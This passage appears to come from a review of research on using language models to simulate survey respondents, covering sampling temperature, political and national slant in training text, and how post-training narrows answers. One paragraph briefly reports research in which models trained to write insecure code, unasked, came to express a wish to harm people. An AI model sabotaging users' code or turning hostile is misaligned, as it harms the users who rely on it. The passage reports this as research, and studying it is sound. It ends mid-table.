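In their tests with stated targets, Jang and colleagues measured gaps from 3.75 to over 16 in GPT-4o. The interface they used allows temperatures up to 2. On 13 of the Pew questions, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 reduced the distance only from 0.490 to 0.463.

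Studies disagree about the effect of temperature, possibly because the gaps differ from study to study. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports almost no practical difference between temperatures of 0.2 and 2.0, and *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports stable averages and spreads across three settings. But in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a higher temperature visibly broadened the simulated decisions in an operations-management experiment and brought them closer to the human ones.

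Meister and colleagues got mixed results when they rescaled the token probabilities. The distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273 for GPT-4, about as low as with its strings of answers, but only from 0.495 to 0.469 for Llama 3 70B.

High temperatures also damage the output. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that a higher temperature made models less likely to give everyone the same answer but produced more invalid replies, and settled on 0.9. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a study of demand for nappies, the replies turned to nonsense above 1.8.

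Even where a higher temperature widens the spread of answers, it can't fix a model that favours the wrong answer, because it makes the shares more equal without changing their order. If 45% of real people support a policy and the model puts support at 80%, a higher temperature lowers the model's figure towards 50% but never to 45%. It can also make a correct average wrong. When answers cluster at one end of a scale, flattening the distribution pulls the mean towards the middle, regardless of the real mean. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes this side effect, though in that paper a lower temperature made the estimates worse with every prompting method.

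Researchers can choose the temperature by fitting it to real answers. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) used half of a human sample to do this, and the match in means and standard deviations kept improving as the temperature rose. But the adjustment works on one question at a time, and people's answers to different questions are related. If two almost identical questions each had 60% support, real people would nearly always answer both the same way, but independent random draws would give contradictory answers 48% of the time.

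*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes the variation between a model's repeated runs as noise around one fixed judgement, whereas people differ because they judge differently. A test by Lee and Wang (2026) supports the distinction. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, they gave three models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them fill in another. They compared the resulting correlations between questionnaires with those in a human panel. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average error in these correlations rose from 0.25 at the default temperature to 0.36 when they raised the temperature by 0.4. The other two models also got worse with each increase, but the test covered only six pairs of questionnaires and 40 people per pair.

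Giving the model a person's real answers restored the spread much better than changing the temperature did. Lee and Wang measured how evenly Llama's answers covered a five-point scale, from 0 bits (everyone gives the same answer) to 2.32 bits (all five answers are equally common). People's answers scored 2.20. At the same temperature, Llama's scored 1.24 when it had no information about the person and 2.01 when it had that person's answers to a personality questionnaire.

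## The political and cultural slant of training text

Drawing answers at random restores the spread of a population only if the model starts from the right probabilities, and it learns those largely from its training text. Text records how often people write an opinion down, not how many people hold it. Suppose two camps are equal in size, but one writes three times as much. The busier camp then fills 75% of the text. More generally:

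share of the text = (share of people × documents per person) / (the same product added up over all camps)

If 30% of people hold a view and each writes three times as much as each other person, their view makes up 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, of the text, so a minority opinion looks like the majority one.

Representative personas can correct an imbalance between groups if the text shows who wrote it, but not an imbalance within a group. If half of a party's voters support a tariff and the supporters write three times as much as the opponents, a persona that names the party still produces 75% support in the simulation.

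China is a real example of some sources supplying far more text than others. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open multilingual training set, for passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so other websites had apparently copied much of this text.

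Differences in how much people write probably explain why simulated opinions centre on the wrong point better than they explain why those opinions vary too little. People with strong opinions presumably write about them more often, so training text should contain too many strong views. But when Pohl and colleagues had six models invent opinions for British participants, the models produced too few strong views.

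### The political balance of open training data

Most AI companies don't publish their training data, so Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three open models whose training data doesn't overlap: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They randomly sampled English text from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and left out code and mathematics. For OLMo 3, they also examined two post-training sets, one of example conversations and one of paired answers that teach the model which to prefer.

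Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covered both centrist and non-political documents. If only one model labelled a document as left- or right-leaning, the document received that label. If one model labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, it received Gemma's label.

| Training data | Documents | Left | Right | Left share of leaning documents (calculated) |
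|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3, pre-training) | 473,837 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 64% |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3, late pre-training) | 188,107 | 3.1% | 1.8% | 62% |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, pre-training) | 194,335 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 69% |
| The Pile (Pythia, pre-training) | 174,849 | 4.5% | 1.8% | 72% |
| OLMo 3 example conversations | 144,927 | 2.3% | 0.4% | 86% |
| OLMo 3 preference pairs | 223,736 | 1.9% | 0.4% | 82% |

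All six sets contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The Pile comes close to the 75% in the invented example. The post-training sets contain less political content than the pre-training text, but that content is more one-sided.

The true imbalance may be larger. On 2,923 human-labelled American news articles, the two models correctly classified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. They misclassified left-leaning text as neutral more often than right-leaning text, which would happen if they treated mildly progressive views as the default. As a separate check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 news outlets in three of the pre-training sets and found that 80% to 86% came from left-leaning outlets. This check is weaker than it looks because 74 of the 94 outlets were classed as left-leaning.

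An overall left–right balance hides large differences between issues. Ceron and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. These are the results for RefinedWeb:

| Policy | Support among documents that take a side (calculated) |
|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 79% |
| Liberal society (minority rights, gender equality) | 76% |
| A larger welfare state | 68% |
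| Open foreign policy (trade, alliances) | 61% |
| Restrictive migration policy | 46% |
| Law and order | 43% |
| Spending restraint | 29% |
| Free markets and deregulation | 26% |

A simulation that copied this text would be far off on a question about deregulation if the public is evenly split, but only slightly off on migration. These figures are shares of documents, though, and a document that criticises one merger isn't equivalent to a voter who opposes free markets.

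Ceron and colleagues measured the models' own stances using 239 statements, such as "Childcare being free for all parents for at least three days a week", from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. Each model responded to every statement 2,160 times, with varied wording and instructions. They then calculated each model's stance on each of the eight policies, from −1 (always opposed) to 1 (always in favour), and compared it with the balance of support and opposition in the training text.

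The models' stances mostly leaned left. They had almost no stance on law and order, where the training text was also least one-sided. The correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data averaged 0.88, and it was 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model, which was trained on Dolma 3.

### How far the correlation supports a cause

Each of these correlations rests on only eight points, one for each policy. The different training sets are also so alike that a model's stances match text it never saw. Falcon 2 has a correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb, its own training data, and RefinedWeb has a correlation of 0.997 with the Pile. If A, B and C stand for Falcon 2, RefinedWeb and the Pile, the third correlation has to lie within these limits:

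r(A,C) = r(A,B) × r(B,C) ± √[(1 − r(A,B)²) × (1 − r(B,C)²)]

This gives a correlation of 0.84 to 0.91 between Falcon 2 and the Pile. Pythia, which was actually trained on the Pile, reached only 0.66, perhaps because many of its answers were invalid. So the correlations don't show which text a model was trained on. They also don't measure the strength of opinions, since a model whose stances were all twice as strong would score the same.

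Public opinion might follow a similar pattern across these issues. If so, a model that represented voters perfectly would also match the text. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared models with both text and people. They asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases. Between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had also given their opinion on each case. For each case, they searched five training sets for relevant documents and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the court's decision.

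The instruction-tuned OLMo model's answers correlated with its own training text at 0.63, while most models' answers had no significant correlation with the public's. GPT-4o and two OLMo models matched three of the training sets significantly more closely than they matched the survey respondents. However, Llama 3 70B was one of the eight models and also judged the documents, so any slant in its judgement could make the models and the text look more alike. Both studies also asked the models for their own views, without a persona, so they measured the default from which a simulation starts rather than the simulated population.

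In an experiment, Waight and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 2 13B on Chinese state-scripted news, other state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web text. Every copy then received the same English post-training. When asked about China in Chinese, the copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles answered more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects, so the effect depended on the content of the text as well as the language.

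This shows that slanted text can shift a model's answers, but not how much ordinary web text shifts an American or British silicon sample. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text, and articles concentrated at the end of training may have a larger effect than the same articles scattered through trillions of words.

Different companies' models often make similar mistakes, as they should if similar training text is the main cause. Bang and colleagues compared GPT and Claude models of similar accuracy and found that their errors correlated at 0.68 to 0.81. But in the vaccine-safety test by Huang and Lee, GPT-5.4-mini was too favourable on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was too sceptical and Gemini 3 Flash was almost exactly right. A slant common to all large training sets can't explain these differences, so the companies' private data, their post-training or the way each model plays a role must also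 matter.

### Countries and languages

People in some countries write far less of the text that models learn from, because fewer of them are online or their languages barely appear in training sets. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first widely used test of how this affects models' answers. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, along with the answers people gave in each country.

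By default, the one assistant tested, made by Anthropic, gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, though some of its answers were far from everyone's. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

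Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers towards those of people in that country, but sometimes much too far. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model's figure was 0.8% by default and 73.9% when the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

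Most of the model's training text was in English, and North Americans supplied most of the human feedback, so the study can't show which caused the pattern. Comparisons between models from different countries have the same problem. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region influences the choice of training data, the languages a model supports and the rules for moderating its answers.

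The size and direction of the errors are clearer for life satisfaction. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey. They gave four models each person's country, income, health, employment, sense of freedom and other details, and asked them to predict the person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression trained on part of the same survey.

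Pataranutaporn and colleagues then calculated how much more or less satisfied people in each country were than similar people in the United States. The real differences ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points. The models' estimates mostly fell between −0.5 and +0.5, and those from Llama 3.3 70B stayed within 0.2 of zero. For a country at the bottom of the real range, an estimate of −0.5 would be 1.6 points too high. The researchers note that a shift of 0.4 points is comparable to the effect of unemployment or marriage. The models overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya and underestimated it in Latin American countries such as Mexico and Colombia.

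Errors were generally larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet use, as the training-text explanation predicts. But the models were also least accurate for people who reported low satisfaction, wherever they lived. A model that gave nearly everyone a 7 would make its largest errors in the least satisfied countries, many of them poor, even if its training text represented every country equally. The errors in Latin America are harder to explain this way, because the models underestimated high satisfaction there rather than overestimating low satisfaction.

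The models also gave income the same weight in every country, although its actual link to satisfaction was much steeper in less developed countries. They understated the link there and overstated it in richer countries, as they might if they had learned one average relationship and applied it everywhere.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested whether naming a respondent's country improves the simulation. The study used two small open models to simulate 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey. When the personas included only sex, age and year of birth, the simulated country averages had a typical correlation of −0.03 with the real ones across 42 questions. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and adding further details brought no consistent improvement. Averaging the real answers from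 neighbouring countries, without a language model, came closer to each country's real average than any version of the simulation.

Wang argues that a model makes a fixed assumption about a country from its name, and that personal details don't change this assumption. The assumption could come from reported survey results or from the country's reputation, and we can't tell which from a correct ranking of countries. The source matters for starting distributions because foreigners may have written much of the text about a small country. A model could then learn what outsiders believe about the country's people rather than what those people believe.

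Larger and newer models still do worse outside the countries that dominate the internet. On Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and GlobalOpinionQA, the best of the sixteen models that Bang and colleagues tested was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17 respondents, compared with its average of 23 across all seven survey programmes. A sample that small typically misses a true share of 50% by 12 to 14 percentage points.

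The same inequality can exist within a country. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that when Tan and colleagues simulated Singaporeans, they got the best results for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. The larger errors for Republicans in Pew's American test might have a similar cause, though naming a party in the persona should correct for some of the imbalance in the training text.

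The effect of the prompt's language seems to depend on the question. Durmus and colleagues found that translating the prompt didn't make the model's answers match the views of people who speak that language. But when Waight and colleagues asked commercial models about Chinese politics, the answers were more favourable to the government in Chinese than in English. Human judges comparing GPT-3.5's answers in the two languages picked the Chinese one as more favourable 75% of the time. Across 37 other countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere, the less free the press was, the more the local-language answers tended to favour the government compared with the English ones. Where the press is less free, translating the prompts to make a simulation more authentic could therefore make the simulated respondents more favourable to the government than real ones are.

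### Opinions that change over time

Training text also mixes opinions from different years. Suppose support for a policy rises steadily from 30% to 70% over twenty years, and people write about it equally often each year. Average support in the text is then 50%, which was correct ten years ago but is 20 points too low today. If half of the text comes from the last five years, the average rises to 55%. The baseline a model learns therefore depends on when people wrote most about an issue, which for controversial issues is probably while opinion is still divided.

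A model could distinguish between periods if the documents carried dates and the prompt specified a year. Even then, it would have less text about any single year than about all the years combined, and none about the months after training ended.

There is little direct evidence of blending. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compared one model with the American National Election Studies of 2020 and 2024 on eight questions. On gun regulation, the model leaned towards the socially desirable answer, relative to real respondents, in one survey and away from it in the other. This could happen if the model's baseline stayed fixed while public opinion moved from one side of it to the other, but a single question is very weak evidence.

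Bang and colleagues used American polls from late 2026 to test whether outdated information was the models' main problem. They put 29 recent results in the prompt, either from other questions in the same week's polls or from the previous week's edition of the target poll. The best model's worth rose only from 30 respondents to 31 with the same week's results and to 33 with the previous edition. Old information was therefore probably not the main source of error on those polls. However, most of the results concerned other questions and might not show that opinion had moved on a particular issue.

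### Separating the text from post-training

Post-training could also give a model a left-leaning default. Its effect is hard to separate from that of pretraining in the OLMo 3 data, because the text used in both stages leans left. But post-training did not create the lean in this model family. Ceron and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 base model already took the same side as the later versions, although its stance wasn't statistically significant on two of the eight policies.

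Training on example conversations may have strengthened the slant. On five of the eight policies, including migration and welfare, the conversations were significantly more one-sided than the pre-training text. The correlation between the stances in the data and those of the model rose only from 0.91 in late pre-training to 0.96 after training on the conversations, but it would have stayed the same if every stance had become stronger by the same proportion.

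Two other findings suggest that post-training has a limited role. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training on human feedback and saw no strong effect on which countries' opinions the model resembled. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' answers on the court cases and their post-training data. Neither result concerns the spread of answers, which post-training could narrow without changing whose opinions the model most resembles.

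Post-training can't have caused a gap between simulated and real survey answers that already exists in the base model, so the natural first test is to compare base models with their post-trained versions. The test should have the models answer as personas and compare their answers with real survey answers, because the opinion a base model gives on childcare without a persona doesn't show how it would simulate a thousand parents.

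A stronger test would change the text and keep the post-training fixed, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese news. Researchers could train one model on text with the usual political balance and another on text in which each side of an issue has the same share as in a national poll, then give both the same post-training and personas. If the imbalance in the text causes the wrong starting opinions, the second model's toplines should be closer to the poll, with the largest improvements on the issues where the original text was most lopsided.

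## Base models compared with the same models after alignment training

A base model and its post-trained version learned from the same pre-training text, so any difference in their survey answers must come from the later training or from how the researcher questioned them. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of the two kinds of model in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They put 1,498 questions from 15 Pew surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and read the answers from the token probabilities. Their score rescales the Wasserstein distance between the models' and respondents' answers so that 1 is a perfect match.

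None of the nine models matched the American public as well as even the least typical of 60 demographic groups did. OpenAI's post-trained models were further off than its base models, as these scores for two of them show:

| Match with the answers of | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative people | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
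| People with incomes below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| People with incomes of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The answers from text-davinci-003 were further than davinci's from those of every group in the table, although Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift from people with low incomes and moderate views towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. Liberals and the rich became its closest match only because its distance from them grew less than its distance from other groups.

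The main reason was that text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of the probability on a single option for most questions. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. Telling the models to answer as a member of a group improved the match a little, but they still represented some groups better than others.

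AI21's post-trained model stayed close to its base models, so training on human feedback may not always have this effect. The comparison is loose because the companies published little about their models. One of AI21's supposed base models may already have had some instruction tuning, and davinci may not be the exact model OpenAI used to make text-davinci-003. The base models may also have matched respondents better partly because they spread their token probabilities almost evenly, and an even spread is never very far from anyone's answers.

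### Answering in role and estimating percentages

Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided both problems by using matched pairs of open models and free-text answers. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3 32B on 59 four-option questions about the economy from a September 2019 Pew survey. Each model answered under seven conditions. One prompt described nobody in particular, and the others described the respondent as a Democrat, a Republican, very liberal, very conservative, Protestant or upper-income.

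The tests covered both emulation (answering in role) and estimation (stating percentages). The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers. A uniform guess scores 0.271.

| | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
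| OLMo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

In emulation, the base version was closer than the aligned version to the human answers in all 21 combinations of model and condition. By this measure, it was still hardly better than a uniform guess, which it beat in only 11 of the 21. But it beat the uniform guess in 20 on Wasserstein distance, so the base models captured some information about opinion. When they assigned too many people to a wrong answer, that answer was usually next to the right one.

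Two answers from a post-trained model to the same question had 8 to 14 times as much overlap in two-word phrases as two answers from the base model, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

The two kinds of model also made opposite errors about how much groups differ. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the survey and in the simulation. The differences were about 70% of their real size in the base models and about twice their real size in the post-trained models. The base models also reproduced more accurately which groups differed most.

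The 70% figure is probably too high. With about 80 usable answers per question, two samples from the same population with evenly spread answers would differ by a total variation distance of about 0.11 by chance alone. Some of the difference between the base models' simulated groups must therefore be noise, unless the researchers corrected for it.

The prompts may also explain part of the contrast. The base models continued an interview, whereas the post-trained models were told to generate the response that a person with a given attribute would give, which sounds like a request for the typical response. Between 13% and 21% of the base models' answers were too garbled for the judging model to classify, so the results exclude them. If people with some opinions are harder to imitate coherently, this exclusion would distort the remaining distribution.

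When asked to estimate percentages, the post-trained version did better in two of the three pairs. The exception was OLMo 3 7B, where post-training reduced the error for the public as a whole from 0.235 to 0.175 but increased it for four of the six groups, most of all the very conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, had the lowest error at 0.142. A pollster who wants only the topline is therefore better off asking a strong post-trained model for percentages, while someone who needs simulated individuals for a debate may do better with a base model.

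The distinction between base and post-trained models explains much of the disagreement among earlier studies. Argyle and colleagues got encouraging results from GPT-3, a base model, whereas ChatGPT's ratings of social groups varied far too little. Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that the studies with negative results mostly tested post-trained models.

The distinction doesn't obviously explain the base models' nearly even splits on census questions in 2023. The method of reading the answers probably matters. When Grief-Albert and colleagues repeated the emulation test with token probabilities, the base versions of Qwen3 were still closer to people than the post-trained versions at every size, but the 14B base model was little better than a uniform guess. When the same model answered in its own words, it had clearly beaten a uniform guess on Wasserstein distance.

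### Questions that unite people and questions that divide them

Post-training seems to help on some questions and hurt on others. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on a benchmark of 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests. The models predicted how a group's answers were distributed. A perfect prediction scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

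The effect of post-training depended on how much people agreed with each other. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by the normalised entropy of the human answers, which is higher when people disagree more. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and above an entropy of about 0.8 the post-trained models did worse than the base models.

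Human answers to the World Values Survey have an average entropy of 0.77, close to the 0.8 of a four-option question that splits people 55/25/15/5. A typical opinion question is therefore near the entropy at which post-training stops helping, and the questions on which a researcher would most want to simulate a debate are often above it.

The correlation between the entropy of human answers and the gain from post-training was −0.942. It is so strong partly because the calculation used averages over groups of similar questions, which hide the variation between individual questions.

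A pattern like this can also arise when neither model knows anything about the question. Suppose one model always predicts a 55/45 split and another always predicts 80/20, and both happen to pick the majority answer. If people split 95/5, the first is off by 40 points and the second by 15. If they split 55/45, the first is right and the second is off by 25. Base models often give nearly even token probabilities, so they will look accurate on divisive questions and inaccurate on questions where most people agree.

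Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from token probabilities but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, because they had found that stated percentages worked better for post-trained models. Using the method that suits each kind of model is reasonable for a benchmark, but it mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the method. The comparison is also between something close to emulation and estimation, so it can't be used to measure how much post-training narrows the answers a model gives in role.

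The same difficulty affects Hu and colleagues' attempt to separate the benefits of post-training from its harms. They used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that works through another variable and the part that doesn't. Post-training lowered the score by 1.74 points by reducing entropy and raised it by 6.46 points in other ways, for a net gain of about 4.7 points. They attribute the 6.46 points to better instruction following, but some of that gain could come from switching to stated percentages.

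Post-trained models with more than about 10 billion parameters usually beat their base versions, while smaller ones tended to do worse than theirs. OLMo 3 7B, the exception in the Pew test, fits this pattern. Perhaps small models have learned too little about public opinion for their confident estimates to be accurate, so less confident ones do better.

### How a reward changes the shares of answers

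Preference training can turn a broad distribution into a narrow one even when the developer penalises any departure from the base model. In the usual procedure, raters compare pairs of responses, and the developer converts their choices into a single number for each response, called the reward. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the standard formula for this step, the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

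The developer then adjusts the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the base model. If b is the base model's probability of a response, p is the new probability and r is the reward, the training maximises

Σ p × r − β × Σ p × ln(p / b)

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the new model from the base model, and β sets how heavily it counts. To find the maximum, one sets the derivative with respect to each p to zero, while keeping the total of the probabilities at 1. This requires r − β × ln(p / b) to have the same value for every response, and rearranging gives

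new probability ∝ base probability × e^(r / β)

Suppose a base model splits its answers 50/30/20, and the first answer has a reward advantage of 2β over the other two. Alignment training multiplies that answer's weight by e², or about 7.39, which turns 50 into 369. The other two weights stay at 30 and 20, so the first answer's share rises from 50% to 369 / (369 + 30 + 20), or 88%.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
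|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| First answer has an advantage of 2β | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Same reward, but half the penalty | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Third answer has an advantage of 2β | 22% | 13% | 65% |

Preference training can also move the centre of a distribution. In the last row, a view that one in five people hold becomes the view of two in three. If all the rewards are equal, the shares don't change, so the distribution narrows only if some answers receive higher rewards than others.

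The raters' preference can be mild. If 60% of them prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward advantage of ln(60 / 40), or 0.41. If the base model is evenly split, training with β = 1 would make it choose A 60% of the time, as the raters do. With β = 0.1, it would choose A 98% of the time.

Hu and colleagues give a related explanation of their results. Pre-training heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something that people write, so the model learns to cover every opinion in the text. The penalty in preference training swaps the two distributions being compared, so it is very small when the model drops a rare answer.

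Real training runs stop before they reach the exact optimum, so the formula describes a tendency rather than a finished model. Also, raters mostly judge responses to users' requests, not answers that a model gives while simulating a survey respondent. The formula does not predict how far preferences learned from those ratings carry over to simulated survey answers.

### Where the preference might come from

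One possible source is typicality bias, a preference among raters for familiar text. The main reference for this idea is *Verbalized sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025). As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises it, raters tend to favour responses to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) emphasises that the problem is in the rating data as well as the training method, so a better algorithm alone would not remove it.

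Suppose that typicality bias adds α × ln(b) to the reward for a response, so that likelier responses get higher rewards. The new probability is then proportional to b^(1 + α/β). If α = 2β, training cubes the base probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, so a 50/30/20 split becomes 78/17/5. The most common answer gains probability regardless of its content.

Rewarding typical answers affects groups differently from rewarding one particular opinion. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a tax, and a base model shrinks that difference to 70% of its real size, as in the Pew test. The table shows how each reward would change that model's answers, with a strength of α = 2β for typicality and an advantage of 2β for supporting the tax.

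| Support for the tax | Democrats | Republicans | Topline | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Base model | 57% | 43% | 50% | 14 points |
| After a reward for typical answers | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 points |
| After a reward for supporting the tax | 91% | 85% | 88% | 6 points |

In this example, rewarding typical answers doubles the real gap between the parties, as post-training did in the tests by Grief-Albert and colleagues. The strength of the reward was chosen to produce that doubling, but a reward for one opinion could not double the gap at any strength, because it pushes both parties in the same direction. The exaggerated group differences are therefore evidence that the models lost the rarer answers within each group, and that a general slant towards one side was not the main effect on those questions.

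Typicality is a weaker explanation for the excess of neutral answers in the British experiment by Pohl and colleagues. Training that rewards caution would explain it more directly, because developers often discourage assistants from taking sides. Santurkar and colleagues found that post-trained models refused only 1–2% of multiple-choice questions, even though developers had encouraged them to avoid contentious issues. On a five-point scale, a model can avoid an issue without refusing by choosing the midpoint.

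Rewards for caution would come from the instructions companies give their raters. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that preference training is partly a survey and partly content moderation. Like a survey, it collects people's judgements and adds them up, but it doesn't meet the usual survey standards. Companies don't clearly define the population their raters are supposed to represent. They tell the raters in advance what a good response looks like, then filter out disagreements or reduce them to a single verdict.

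The choice of raters can matter a lot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two sets of ratings and found that raters systematically contradicted themselves. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In the formula, such a reversal would favor the other answer.

Some circumstantial evidence suggests that raters' views influence the models. The groups that OpenAI's post-trained models matched best in 2023 resembled the raters described in the company's paper on InstructGPT, an earlier assistant. Those raters were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65, an age group that all nine models represented poorly. Santurkar and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, since OpenAI has not published the ratings behind its commercial models. The base models also represented older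 people poorly, and raters could not have caused that.

If rating rules distort simulations, they should distort them most for attitudes that developers discourage. Hu and colleagues found that even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on questionnaires about manipulative behaviour and belief in conspiracies. But the models did just as badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, where the rules presumably matter less. The comparison also didn't show how base models did on the same questionnaires.

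### One character playing everyone

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic focus on who is answering rather than on which answers earn a reward. They say a base model learns to simulate many kinds of characters because its training text contains the words of real people, fictional characters and machines. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, a helpful character called the Assistant, which users talk to.

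Grief-Albert and colleagues apply this idea to surveys. When a post-trained model answers as a Democrat, it may be simulating the Assistant playing a Democrat. A thousand personas would then all be the Assistant playing different roles, so they would have more in common than a thousand people do. The idea also explains why the same models are good at estimating public opinion, since a helpful assistant would answer a factual question about it as accurately as it could.

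Much of the evidence for the persona selection model comes from outside survey research. For example, when developers train a model to write insecure code that users didn't ask for, it can also start to write that it wants to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that the training makes the Assistant more like a character who would sabotage code, and such a character is likely to be malicious in other ways too.

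One of their experiments is closer to the problem of drawing answers at random. The prompt, written in the user's voice, said that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks the model had to do. One was a simple probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and the other was a harmful task, which it tends to avoid. The prompt ended just before the result of the flip. The model continued with the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had distorted the model's prediction of a random event, even in text written in the user's voice.

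Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains. Grief-Albert and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training makes all outputs less varied and no character is involved. The exaggerated group differences fit both explanations. A model playing a Democrat would exaggerate the differences if it were trying to make the character recognisable, but simply cubing the model's answer probabilities would exaggerate them too.

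Researchers might be able to test whether the narrowing depends on the Assistant or the chat format by giving a post-trained model the same plain interview transcript that the base models received in the Pew test. According to Marks and colleagues, post-trained models usually continue text much as base models do if the prompt leaves out the chat format. Answers as varied as the base model's would mean that the narrowing does depend on the Assistant or the chat format. Narrow answers would be harder to interpret, because the coin-flip experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect other text too.

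### The training stages of OLMo 3

The developers of OLMo 3 released copies of the model from each stage of its post-training, so researchers can look for the stage at which the answers narrow. Pohl and colleagues found no general trend in accuracy across these stages.

This finding is only weak evidence against explanations that attribute wrong starting opinions to post-training. The test appears to have used the paper's main task, which supplied the participant's real initial stance, so a model could do well by staying close to it. Post-training could have greatly narrowed the range of opinions that OLMo 3 generates when no stance is supplied, without changing the result.

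In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) directly measured the variety of OLMo 3's output. They tested 13 versions of the 7B model on 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and mathematics to stories and contested moral questions. For each prompt, they generated 16 outputs and calculated how much they differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers immediately.

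| | Instruct | Think | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | −38 | −62 | |
| Training on preference pairs | −23 | −4 | |
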